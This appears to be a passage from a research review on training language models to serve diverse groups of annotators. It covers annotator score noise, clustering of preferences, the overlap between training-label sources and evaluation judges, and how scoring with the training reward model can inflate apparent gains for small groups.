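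The regional figures from Ding and colleagues show the same pattern. Before any purchases, label quality differed by only 2.3 points between the best and worst US regions, so max-min across regions would have almost no gap to close. Within each region, the lowest tenth of people were 18 to 20 points below the average. However, each person's score rests on just 30 questions. If single-question scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, chance alone would put the lowest tenth about 13 points below the average, so well over half of the observed gap could be noise.

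Clustering annotators by their choices avoids fixing the groups in advance, but it can only find preferences on which the candidate answers differ. With ordinary sampled answers, it might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones and miss religious differences. Chakraborty and colleagues reported perfect sorting, but their simulated annotators formed unusually distinct groups, so the result is weak evidence of how well clustering would sort real annotators.

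### Who or what judges success

The studies differ in what they count as success, and often the same model supplies both the preferences and the verdict.

| Study | Source of training labels | What scored the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same GPT-4o judge |
| Chakraborty and colleagues (Tulu2-7B) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Sana and colleagues | PRISM participants | GPT-5.2, using principles written by US adults |
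| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people | GPT-4o-mini |
| Ding and colleagues | A model, on behalf of invented characters | Further labels of the same kind, and 13 people in a small test |
| Bakker and colleagues | People in the UK | New ratings from people in the UK |

Of these six, only Bakker and colleagues had people rate the output according to their own views. They found that no rule reliably did better than the others on the measure it was designed to maximize.

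Held-out comparisons are easy to run and close to the original preferences, but they test choices between existing answers instead of the answers a trained model writes. Ding and colleagues tested both. When predicting choices under the priority setting, WAPA with 20% of the labels recovered most of the gain from using all of them. To test written answers, the 13 people ranked free answers by how well they suited a character's description, in 128 rankings. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, about the same as the 2.31 of the model trained on every label, and better than the 2.75 for buying labels at random. But the model trained on every label came first more often, in 38% of rankings compared with 27% for WAPA. The answers came from an earlier version of the training with equal weights, so the human test doesn't check the priority setting.

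Scoring a policy with the reward model that trained it can overstate the policy's gains, especially for the worst-off group. Suppose 16 answers are equally good for a small group, and the error in that group's reward model has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The answer with the highest estimated reward will look about 1.8 units better than it is. For a large group, where the standard deviation is only 0.3, the overestimate is about 0.5 units. Training therefore seems to help small groups most even when it has helped nobody, which makes a max-min policy in particular look better than it is. A second reward model, fitted to different members of the same group, would remove much of this bias.

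An AI judge that took no part in training avoids that problem but applies its own standard. In the study by Ali and colleagues, two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of 50 answers 85% of the time. Random errors at this rate would mostly cancel out over many prompts, but consistent errors would not. If the judge recognized emotional awareness mainly in phrasing that liberal raters like, models trained on liberal ratings would score higher without serving anyone better. To test for this bias, researchers could have liberal and conservative raters score answers from models trained on each group's ratings.
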